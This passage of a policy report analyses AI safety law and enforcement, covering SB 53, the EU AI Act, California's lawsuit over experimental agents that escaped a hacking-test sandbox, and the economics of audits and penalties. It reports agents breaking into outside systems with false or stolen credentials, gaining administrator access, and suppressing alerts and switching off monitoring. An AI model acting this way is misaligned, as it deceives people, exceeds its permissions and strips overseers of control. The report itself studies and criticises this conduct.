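California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considers the attack below SB 53's reporting threshold. That position follows fairly directly from the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which counts loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The accounts of this attack describe damage to computer systems. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets a very high threshold for a catastrophe.

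The closest fit is the clause on models that deceive their developer. It requires no injury, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception and applies only if a catastrophe has become materially more likely. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and lawyers could argue over whether such a test was designed to provoke an escape and whether breaking into a website makes a catastrophe more likely. A company that wanted to avoid reporting would have good arguments on both points.

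SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, would probably have covered the attack. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm. Such incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law.

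European law, by contrast, required OpenAI to report the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article by Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare. OpenAI did tell the European AI Office. The EU AI Act's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, states the duty more clearly. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt, and names cyberattacks as an example.

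According to the same analysis, European law may not cover future incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An attack that the developer stopped early might cause none of these, even if it revealed the same weakness in the sandbox. The Act also applies to models that companies offer in Europe, whereas the attackers were experimental versions. If a future incident involved a model unrelated to any released one, a reluctant developer might argue that it had no obligations under the Act.

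California's gap did little harm, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and OpenAI told the public. It would have mattered more if Hugging Face had not noticed. No deadline would have made OpenAI report sooner, because in both places the deadline is counted from when the company learns of the incident. A developer with poor monitoring may learn of an incident late or never. Reporting rules therefore work best on companies that already monitor for incidents, and a regulator also needs some way to make other companies do so.

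The escape itself was OpenAI's failure, whatever the law required afterwards. The company built the sandbox, chose the models and took charge of monitoring them, and it missed an attack that lasted more than two days. It is now for a court to decide how blameworthy this was.

### California sues under older laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* that the state blames the hack on dangerous models in a flawed testing environment, and that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

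Bonta did not bring the case under SB 53. The complaint's first page cites two older and much broader laws. One, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against public nuisances, which interfere with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. A typical example is a factory that pollutes a river.

A business can also violate the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another law, so Bonta could have based part of his case on a breach of SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists three other claims, which allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance, developed highly capable models without safeguards to match, and deceived people. The alleged deception includes OpenAI's public statements about safety and its agents' use of false or stolen credentials to get into other people's systems. On this theory, OpenAI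 is responsible for its agents' lies much as it would be for an employee's.

SB 53 may have been a poor fit. It enforces a company's published framework, which concerns catastrophes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its "internal policies", which may include promises it never published in a framework. Under SB 53, the state would have had to find a specific promise and show that OpenAI had broken it, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a developer might respond. Under the older laws, the state can argue that the testing was unsafe whatever OpenAI had promised. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

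The state is asking the court for civil penalties, any profits from the practices it calls unlawful, and an order requiring OpenAI to change those practices. The Unfair Competition Law allows at most $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but a court may count every misled customer as a separate violation, and OpenAI has a huge number of customers. The order could matter more than the money because SB 53 gives the state no comparable way to make a developer test its models more safely.

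Most of what California Attorney General Bonta says about OpenAI's conduct is still allegation. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. The company had assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly monitored such tests. Bonta attributes the failure to a culture that puts growth and speed above safety.

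Bonta also criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from the models it was testing. But a good test often requires removing them, as Larkfield's two-month test does, because otherwise the testers would learn only how well the safeguards work. Removing them is dangerous when the sandbox isn't strong enough to contain the model. If a court faulted developers for removing safeguards even when the sandbox was strong enough, they might respond by running weaker tests.

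According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says OpenAI admitted this to the Attorney General's office. The known cases include attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. In another case, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

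A count of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control. Some of the cases may have been trivial. A high count can also reflect a careful search, as it did when Anthropic reviewed its own records. But "over 80" is a minimum, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The company answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents, according to the complaint. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this alleged obstruction as central to the case.

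OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem "that has been identified by every major AI lab". He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical reports and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI also says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to.

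The first part of this defence has some support. Claude models also broke into outside systems during tests. Johnson notes that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions, to control the models they test. But a common practice can still be negligent. Other companies' diesel cars also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and this did not excuse Volkswagen.

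The claim of constructive engagement is harder to reconcile with the complaint. It should also be easier to check, because a court can compare what the state asked for with what OpenAI sent. Vinyas considers the obstruction charge "pretty damning" if true, since OpenAI has publicly stressed the importance of transparency. There may be an innocent explanation, since companies often fight over the scope of a subpoena. Details of a successful escape could also help someone repeat it, though that is a better reason to withhold them from the public than from the state.

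Other developers may also learn from the case to say less. Bonta supports it partly with OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A company that had never looked for this, or never mentioned it, would have given the state less to quote. The obstruction charge makes hiding things from investigators risky too, but they asked their questions only after a public scandal. A developer whose agents had never made the news might still reasonably expect that nobody would ask.

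The lawsuit shows that a state can act against an AI developer without an AI safety law. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to its users. An advantage of these older laws is that a developer did not write them and cannot narrow them by editing its framework. But they are vague about what a developer must do beforehand, and a lawsuit usually comes after the damage. Under public nuisance law, Larkfield could not find out how strong its sandbox had to be until a judge ruled on it, perhaps years from now.

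It is too early to say whether enforcement in California has succeeded. Bonta's office sued about four months after the attack, which is quick for a case this complex. But the claims are untested, and OpenAI could settle on terms that change its testing a great deal or hardly at all.

### The European Commission starts asking

The European Commission can question a developer before anything has gone wrong. It gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models in August 2026 and sent its first requests for information that month. It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

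European law already required OpenAI to report serious incidents in July, but the Commission could not yet fine companies for failing to do so. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack anyway. It may have done so because it took the duty seriously, because enforcement was only weeks away, or because it was about to announce the attack publicly and would have gained nothing by hiding it from regulators. The episode is therefore weak evidence that European law can make a company report an incident it would prefer to hide.

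Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer for failing to supply information it formally requests, or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the main safety duties, which for Larkfield would be $18 million. If OpenAI had answered a formal European request the way Bonta says it answered California's subpoenas, the Commission could have treated the answer itself as an offence, without first proving that the testing was unsafe.

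The Commission then has to understand what it receives, and it has an evaluation staff of 36. If six specialists spent two months checking one model as thoroughly as Larkfield's more expensive test would, each check would take a year of one person's work, and the whole staff could check 36 models a year if it did nothing else. Because there are few frontier developers, 36 people could probably examine the most worrying models closely. They could not also read every report carefully, follow up every incident and examine the models that companies use internally, so they will have to take much of what developers tell them on trust.

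New York's experience suggests that the number of staff matters less than what they do. The city's department looked at 32 companies but missed most of what the comptroller's auditors found. A small European team that picked a few claims and tested them without warning could learn more than a large one that checked whether every document had arrived.

Four months is too short to judge the Commission by results. Asking questions is easy, and even a reluctant developer will usually send some kind of answer. The Commission will face a harder test when a developer argues, as Larkfield would, that a short, cheap evaluation was "appropriate". It will then have to either accept that argument or keep a popular model off the European market.

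## Can a weak safety rule be worse than none?

If the Commission accepted Larkfield's short, cheap evaluation, European law would have done little to make that model safer. A weak rule might even make things worse than no rule, because it can change how a company's staff spend their time, how much its business partners do, and how its managers think about their duties. Economists have studied each of these effects, mostly outside AI, and some of the evidence is much better than the rest.

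### Hours taken from unmeasured research

Some critics of AI regulation fear that researchers will have to abandon important safety work to satisfy an official. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model of this problem, in which workers have several tasks and their employer can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

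In the model, the employer pays the worker a fixed wage plus a bonus tied to each imperfect measure of the results. The employer chooses the bonuses that maximize B − C − R, where B is the value of the work, C is the cost of the effort to the worker, and R is the cost of making the worker's pay depend partly on luck. The worker then decides how much effort to give each task, based on what pays best.

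Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the worker's private cost of effort, C, depends only on total effort, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the smaller the best bonus. It can even be zero if the worker would do some work without a bonus.

A legal penalty for skipping a test has much the same effect as a bonus for running it. Suppose Larkfield and a more willing rival each have 100 hours of researchers' time a week. A certain test finds most of what it can in the first 20 hours, which are worth two safety points each. Each further hour is worth half a point. Every hour of other safety research is worth one point, but no regulator can measure that research. A new law requires 60 hours of the test.

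| Company | Required test | Other safety research | Product work | Safety points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing rival, before the law | 20 hours | 80 hours | 0 hours | 120 |
| Willing rival, after the law | 60 hours | 40 hours | 0 hours | 100 |
| Larkfield, before the law | 10 hours | 10 hours | 80 hours | 30 |
| Larkfield, after the law | 60 hours | 10 hours | 30 hours | 70 |

The law makes the rival's work less useful because the rival had already found the best way to divide its time. Larkfield's safety work improves because most of the extra testing replaces product work. Even if Larkfield gave up all its other research, its score would double to 60. If there were two willing rivals for every company like Larkfield, the gains and losses would cancel out. But if a catastrophe is most likely to come from the least careful company, Larkfield's improvement matters more than the total.

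Because the rule is narrow, making it stricter would do more damage. If the law required 80 hours of the test, the rival's score would fall to 90. According to MIT Sloan's summary of his Nobel lecture, Holmström recommended weaker incentives where some tasks are hard to measure.

The example also assumes that nobody can hire more staff. If the rival found another 40 hours for the test and kept its research going, its score would rise to 140. Extra hours are easier to find for a multiple-choice test, which ordinary engineers can run, than for work that needs scarce specialists.

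Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave pupils answers to a state test to improve the teacher's own performance rating. That was cheating, but their model applies even to honest workers. The research on hospitals that may let unpublished risks grow fits the model better. The crash tests are weaker evidence, because the passenger's side of the RAV4 fell behind the driver's side but did not necessarily get worse. For AI, the story of Alice's misdirected safety work is fictional, and there are no good figures on how much research developers have given up to comply with the new laws.

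### Leaving safety to the next company

Lawmakers often have to choose whether to regulate the company that builds a general-purpose model or the companies that adapt it. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) use a mathematical model to show that the wrong choice can reduce safety.

The model has two main players, a generalist and a specialist. Suppose Larkfield is the generalist and the specialist is Tarrow, another imaginary company, which turns Larkfield's AI model into software that writes up doctors' notes. The regulator first announces whether it will set a minimum level of safety for one company, both or neither. Larkfield then decides how much to invest in the AI model's safety and performance. Tarrow can raise either but not lower it. The companies then sell the product and share the revenue, but if either pulls out of the deal,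 both earn nothing.

Tarrow's minimum applies to the finished product, so any safety that Larkfield has already added counts towards it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a simpler game with safety alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each point of safety in the finished product brings in $1 million, which the companies split equally. Each further point costs more than the last. A company pays $1 million to add 10 points, $6.25 million to add 25, and $25 million to add 50.

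Without a rule, each company adds 25 points, because another point would cost the company more than the $500,000 it would bring in. The product then has 50 points, and each company makes $18.75 million.

Suppose the regulator requires Tarrow's product to have at least 45 points, when it already has 50. Larkfield can now add nothing and rely on Tarrow to reach 45. Larkfield's share of the revenue falls by $2.5 million, but it saves $6.25 million. Tarrow has to spend $20.25 million and keeps only $2.25 million, which is still better than walking away. The product ends up with 45 points instead of 50.

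| Minimum for Larkfield | Minimum for Tarrow | Larkfield adds | Tarrow adds | Finished product | Larkfield's profit | Tarrow's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75m | $18.75m |
| None | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 | $22.5m | $2.25m |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 35 | 45 | $21.5m | $10.25m |
| None | 60 | About 5 | About 55 | 60 | $29.7m | About 0 |
| 35 | None | 35 | 25 | 60 | $17.75m | $23.75m |
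| 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | $21m | $21m |

With these numbers, a minimum for Tarrow alone has no effect below 37.5 points, reduces safety between 37.5 and 50, and increases it above 50. A minimum for Larkfield alone never reduces safety. Well-chosen minimums for both companies make the product safer and both companies richer. Each would gain if both added 30 points, and a law lets each rely on the other to do so. A promise would fail, because Tarrow could save money by adding only 25 after Larkfield had added its 30.

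The published paper proves that some harmful minimum exists in every game with this general type of cost, as long as each company would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. Letting the companies bargain over their shares of the revenue does not remove the problem. But in those simulations, only a narrow range of rules reduced safety, and the reductions were modest. A wider range of rules made both companies better off.

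The result depends heavily on customers paying for safety. If they paid only for performance, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so a rule could not make things worse. Hospitals may well pay for more accurate notes, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against biological weapons. The model therefore fits ordinary product faults better than the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

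Laufer and colleagues also assume that safety is a single quantity, that a regulator can measure it, and that Tarrow can make up for whatever Larkfield leaves out. In practice, Tarrow may be unable to remove dangerous knowledge from a model it did not train. Adapting a model can also accidentally weaken its safeguards, a possibility the game excludes. Competition might reduce the harm, because Tarrow could buy from a more careful developer. Laufer and colleagues present their findings as possibilities within a theoretical model, not as observations of real laws or policy advice.

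The frontier model laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union apply mainly to companies in Larkfield's position, so the model gives little reason to expect them to backfire in this way. New York City's hiring law is closer to the harmful case because it regulates the employers that use the software, not the companies that write it, though the comparison is loose because the law sets no minimum score. Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East that the important question is what each company along the chain needs to contribute, not which one is best placed to prevent harm.

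In a partial parallel from another industry, the law penalised a company for taking more care. In the early days of the internet, the American online service Prodigy hired people to moderate its users' posts, while its competitor CompuServe did not moderate at all. Courts found Prodigy liable for defamatory posts because it moderated, but did not hold CompuServe liable. Congress passed Section 230, which protects online services from such claims, partly because it feared that these rulings would discourage moderation.

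Laufer and colleagues also discuss delivery firms that work for Amazon. Investigators documented both fatal crashes involving these firms and strict Amazon policies that put pressure on them. Amazon denies liability and argues that the contractors are responsible. The case shows why a powerful company might like a rule that applies only to its contractors, but not that such a rule made the roads more dangerous.

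### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known experiment in which a penalty backfired took place in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when some came late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) report counting late arrivals for four weeks and then introducing a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time), while a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

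| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres with the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. A popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine made them feel they were buying extra care.

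Gneezy and Rustichini give another explanation, which does not require anyone's conscience to change. The parents' contract did not specify what would happen if they were late, so they may have feared something serious, such as the centre refusing to take their child. They learned from the fine that nothing worse than a small payment was likely to happen, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

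Such fines do not always backfire. In 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who were late to collect their children from its 32 municipal centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, report that late arrivals fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. The study compares one year with the next, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

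In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. People expected to be late less when there was a fine, and the researchers did not find the shift in moral attitudes that the popular explanation predicts. But people may be bad at predicting their own behaviour, especially when the honest answer is embarrassing.

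It is uncertain how far this applies to companies. A reluctant developer has little sense of duty for a fine to displace, and its managers already compare costs and benefits. Compulsory inspections also reduced injuries in Californian workplaces. A rule is more plausibly harmful at a company whose staff already care about safety, because it could displace that motive. A researcher who used to argue for a test because it protected people might find that managers now ask only whether the law requires it. Nobody has shown that this happens at AI companies.

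Gneezy and Rustichini's own explanation applies more easily here. Before SB 53, Larkfield could not know how California would react if it broke a public safety promise. Now it knows the maximum fine, which it may find cheap. However, California's case against OpenAI under older laws suggests that a developer could face worse than that fine.

### False assurance and a lower normal

A weak rule might also reassure people who would otherwise be careful. If Larkfield advertised that its model complied with every AI safety law, a hospital might skip its own checks, and lawmakers might turn to other problems. Some American judges too readily accepted employers' anti-discrimination policies. This is good evidence that symbols can mislead people in authority, but not that employees would have been better off without the Civil Rights Act.

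Companies may also treat the legal minimum as the normal amount of safety work. The willing rival's directors might ask why it spends more than the law requires when Larkfield does not. The pulp mills are a counterexample, since they generally polluted much less than their permits allowed. However, neighbours and campaigners could see a dirty river and put pressure on the mills, while few people can see enough of an AI developer's safety work to do the same.

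Anthropic dropped its promise to pause soon after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is weak evidence that the company was lowering its standards to the legal minimum. Anthropic gave other reasons for the change and kept some commitments that the law did not require.

There is better evidence that a weak law can limit other laws. California's law was one of the reasons New York weakened its bill, because it gave opponents of the stricter version a convenient alternative. A weak federal law could limit state laws more directly by overriding the stronger ones. People in those states would then lose protection even if no company changed its attitude to safety.

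### Why pass a weak law anyway?

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. Dickens thinks weak rules can do little to prevent human extinction directly, but supports them anyway, mainly for what they might make possible later.

Even a rule that prevents no accidents could make a later rule better, because regulators could learn from it. A government that wanted to restrict dangerous AI would first need to know which companies could build it. A public body that sets safety standards could also work out which rules would help, and settle in advance who would oversee the companies. The Institute for Law & AI values the European duty to report incidents partly because it keeps regulators informed and helps them enforce the rest of the law.

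Weak rules may also reveal warning signs. If companies have to publish test results and cannot punish employees who speak out, the public is more likely to hear about a model that behaves alarmingly. Dickens thinks this could persuade governments to halt development, but warns against relying on it. Reports help only if incidents happen, someone notices them and there is still time to act. A sufficiently capable AI could also behave well in every test.

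The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument only in part. People called for a stronger law afterward, but the attack did not become public through SB 53.

Supporters of weak rules often hope that one law will make the next easier to pass. Dickens reviewed research on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, and found mixed results. A 1983 meta-analysis found that agreeing to the small request sometimes made people less likely to agree to the larger one. Politicians might likewise decide that they have already dealt with AI and do not need another law. Recent American experience is also mixed. Illinois used California's law as a model and added an outside audit within a year, whereas New York weakened its own bill to bring it closer to California's.

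Dickens also has reservations about particular rules, including the familiar worries that safety frameworks may be empty and that developers may learn to pass tests. Rules on protecting model weights would be very useful, but Dickens doubts they could work without being too demanding to count as weak.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) finds it puzzling that some writers call for targeted laws against AI disasters and then oppose the bills that would create them. This objection is strong when the realistic alternative is no law at all, but weaker when a weak bill would replace a stronger one or take up time campaigners could have spent on the stronger one. Dickens thinks publicly supporting SB 53 had almost none of these drawbacks, because no stronger bill was competing with it, but would still rather put most effort into strong rules, partly because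 superintelligent AI may arrive soon.

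## What would make reluctant compliance produce more safety?

Even a strong rule does little good if a company can satisfy it without making its AI safer. Larkfield might lie about its tests, drag out every dispute with the regulator, or pick the cheapest method the law allows. No single remedy addresses all three tactics, and a determined company can weaken any remedy.

### Auditors whom the company does not choose

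Outside audits make lying harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that, without them, California will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. But an auditor that Larkfield hires and can replace has a reason to overlook its lies. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996 Gujarat has made factories with a high potential for pollution hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, takes measurements and reports to the state's pollution board. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors presumably did not take them.

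*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with a different arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Each reading had a 20% chance of being re-checked by engineers from an independent agency, who arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the re-checks.

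Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, often only just within it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the pollution board saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. None of the plants had volunteered for the new system, so this is unusually good evidence that honest checking can make reluctant companies do less harm.

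Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Gujarat's regulator had two advantages that AI regulators lack. It had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and a second engineer could repeat a measurement and expect a similar result.

The experiment is discouraging for Illinois, where developers will choose and pay their own auditors from 2028. The auditors promised under the White House Accord could have the same problem. Responsible Care's outside certification had no detectable effect on emissions, which is another reason to doubt outside audits.

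California has begun by regulating who may call themselves an auditor. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws from September, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one that creates a state registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the registry covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A registry can keep out incompetent auditors and expel dishonest ones. But Gujarat also certified its auditors, and many still filed false reports.

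The proposed ASSURE Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would go further. According to her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Larkfield could not dismiss an evaluator for asking awkward questions, so the bill would remove one of the main pressures that the Gujarat experiment removed.

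Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention who would pay the evaluators or whether anyone would repeat their work. A levy on all large developers could fund a common pool, and a second team could repeat a random sample of evaluations. An evaluator who spends every day among Larkfield's staff, and perhaps hopes to work there, could become too friendly with them, and the state might not notice without these re-checks.

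Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Standards would help because "independent" can otherwise mean very little. Larkfield could still hinder a truly independent evaluator by answering only the exact question asked, taking weeks to grant access to a computer system, or discussing its doubts about a model aloud instead of in writing. Even an honest evaluator can't make up for a law that accepts the weekend test.

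### From a warning to the loss of a licence

A regulator that fines every mistake it discovers may antagonise companies that were trying to comply. But if it always accepts an apology, companies like Larkfield will keep breaking the rules and apologising afterwards.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator begin with persuasion and become tougher only if the company does not cooperate. They drew the regulator's responses as a pyramid, with persuasion as the wide base because most cases should end there. The levels above it are, in order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and its permanent loss. A company that starts to cooperate moves back down.

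Suppose Larkfield needed a licence to sell its model and a regulator judged the weekend test inadequate. The regulator would first explain why and ask for the two-month test. If Larkfield stalled, the regulator would issue a formal warning with a deadline, and then a fine. Even a large fine might be less than the cost of the test and the delay, at least $34 million. But Larkfield earns about $50 million a month, so a month's suspension could cost more than complying. If its managers believed the regulator would go that far, they would probably agree to the two-month test at the first meeting.

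The regulator therefore needs sanctions ranging from mild to severe and a reputation for using them. Ayres and Braithwaite warned against having only a drastic one. If an agency can only send a letter or close the company, it will usually send another letter, because closure would be out of proportion to most offences, and companies know this. The agency also needs staff who can tell whether a company is confused about the rules or resisting them.

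Europe has most of the pyramid, from requests for information to fines and the withdrawal of a model. California can fine a developer but has no licence to take away. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from the state's advisers, which include letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Assure Act would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. These powers could stop a model that was attacking other people's computers, but they would be little use against a company whose tests were poor. To deal with such a company, California would need more sanctions in the middle of the pyramid.

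Some of the evidence from other industries fits this approach. The state agency adjusted its demands to each company's behaviour when it gave a reluctant pulp mill earlier deadlines than a trusted one. Short and Toffel found that facilities kept promises better under close surveillance but worse after an explicit threat, which suggests that regulators should watch everyone and threaten only some. Direct tests are less encouraging. In 2009, Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker studied Australian businesses that had dealt with the country's competition regulator and found mixed support for the theory.

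Larkfield's best defence would be delay. It could agree to everything, send half of what it promised and ask for another meeting. If each step up the pyramid took four months, Larkfield could replace the model before the regulator reached a serious penalty, and then argue that the dispute no longer mattered. Fixed deadlines would help, and so would carrying a company's record over from one model to the next. Ayres and Braithwaite also let a regulator skip steps when the danger was grave.

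### Making the developer prove its case

Under most current laws, Larkfield may release its model unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. A law could reverse this burden of proof by requiring Larkfield to convince a regulator that the model was safe enough, and uncertainty would then count against release. The two-month test would be in Larkfield's interest, because without it the company might not be able to sell the model.

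American drug law shows how much this can matter. In 1960 the Merrell company applied for US approval of thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous. She repeatedly told Merrell that its evidence of safety was inadequate, and the company complained about the delay. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies.

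Merrell had meanwhile given more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand American doctors as an experimental drug, which it could do without approval. An AI developer might use a similar gap by calling a release a "research preview" or by limiting a model to selected partners or internal use. The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI had not released, so a rule about releases would not have stopped it.

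Some proposals would therefore apply earlier. The Assure Act would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. California's advisers also want a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission that could issue and revoke yearly certificates, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. In limited circumstances, the commission could also delay an increase in a company's AI capabilities.

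Approval before training is also difficult because the model does not yet exist and cannot be tested. Larkfield could show that its computers were secure and its sandbox was strong, and could promise to stop if the model's abilities passed a certain level, but it could only predict what those abilities would be.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the broader argument that companies should have to prove their research safe before they continue with it, and that evaluators who look for dangers afterwards are a poor substitute. Its reason is that experts who have warned that AI might cause human extinction cannot agree on how likely this is or how to make AI safe. A commenter objected that evaluators had often helped to get the existing laws passed and taken seriously. Both points can be right. Evaluators can find a danger and persuade lawmakers to act, but a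 company that has to wait for approval gains nothing by keeping its model hard to evaluate.

Companies usually make such a proof in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The company chooses its evidence but must explain why that evidence is enough, so Larkfield would have to defend its weekend test instead of just reporting the score.

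A company can also produce a safety case without learning anything. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, written largely by the defence company BAE Systems, which should have identified the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe. The Nimrod Review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on his investigation, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, and that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified".

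Larkfield's managers already think biological weapons are a far-fetched risk, so they would probably make the same mistake. They would ask their staff to show that the model was safe rather than find out whether it was. The resulting document might be 300 pages long and cite dozens of tests the model had passed. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents and a new name, "risk cases", to remind the people writing them to look for danger. A regulator could also appoint a separate team to argue against approval, and refuse any case that left a serious hazard unresolved.

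Even an excellent safety case needs a reader who can find its weak points. If a regulator had doubts like METR's about Anthropic's risk report, but approved such cases because the consequences of refusing them were too serious, the burden of proof would gradually return to the public.

### Paying for harm

Lawmakers cannot list every fault a model might have. Suppose one of Larkfield's engineers notices that its model sometimes recommends dangerous doses of medicine when people write in Portuguese. No frontier AI law mentions this fault. But if Larkfield had to compensate anyone who got hurt, its managers would have a reason to fix it and look for others like it.

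The two main forms of this liability are negligence, under which Larkfield pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, under which it pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was. Strict liability gives Larkfield a reason to do more of the safety work that no rule names, because it cannot avoid liability by showing that it did what other companies do. Negligence is the usual standard in American accident law, and a court applying it may know little about what Larkfield could have tested. SB 53 added penalties but no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to State Senator Scott Wiener's office. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

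Workers' compensation in the United States provides some evidence that paying for harm makes companies safer. Employers buy insurance that compensates injured workers regardless of fault, and larger employers with more injuries generally pay higher premiums. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that workplace deaths would have been up to a third higher without this system. But an injured worker's employer is easy to identify, and insurers can predict the cost of ordinary accidents from thousands of earlier ones.

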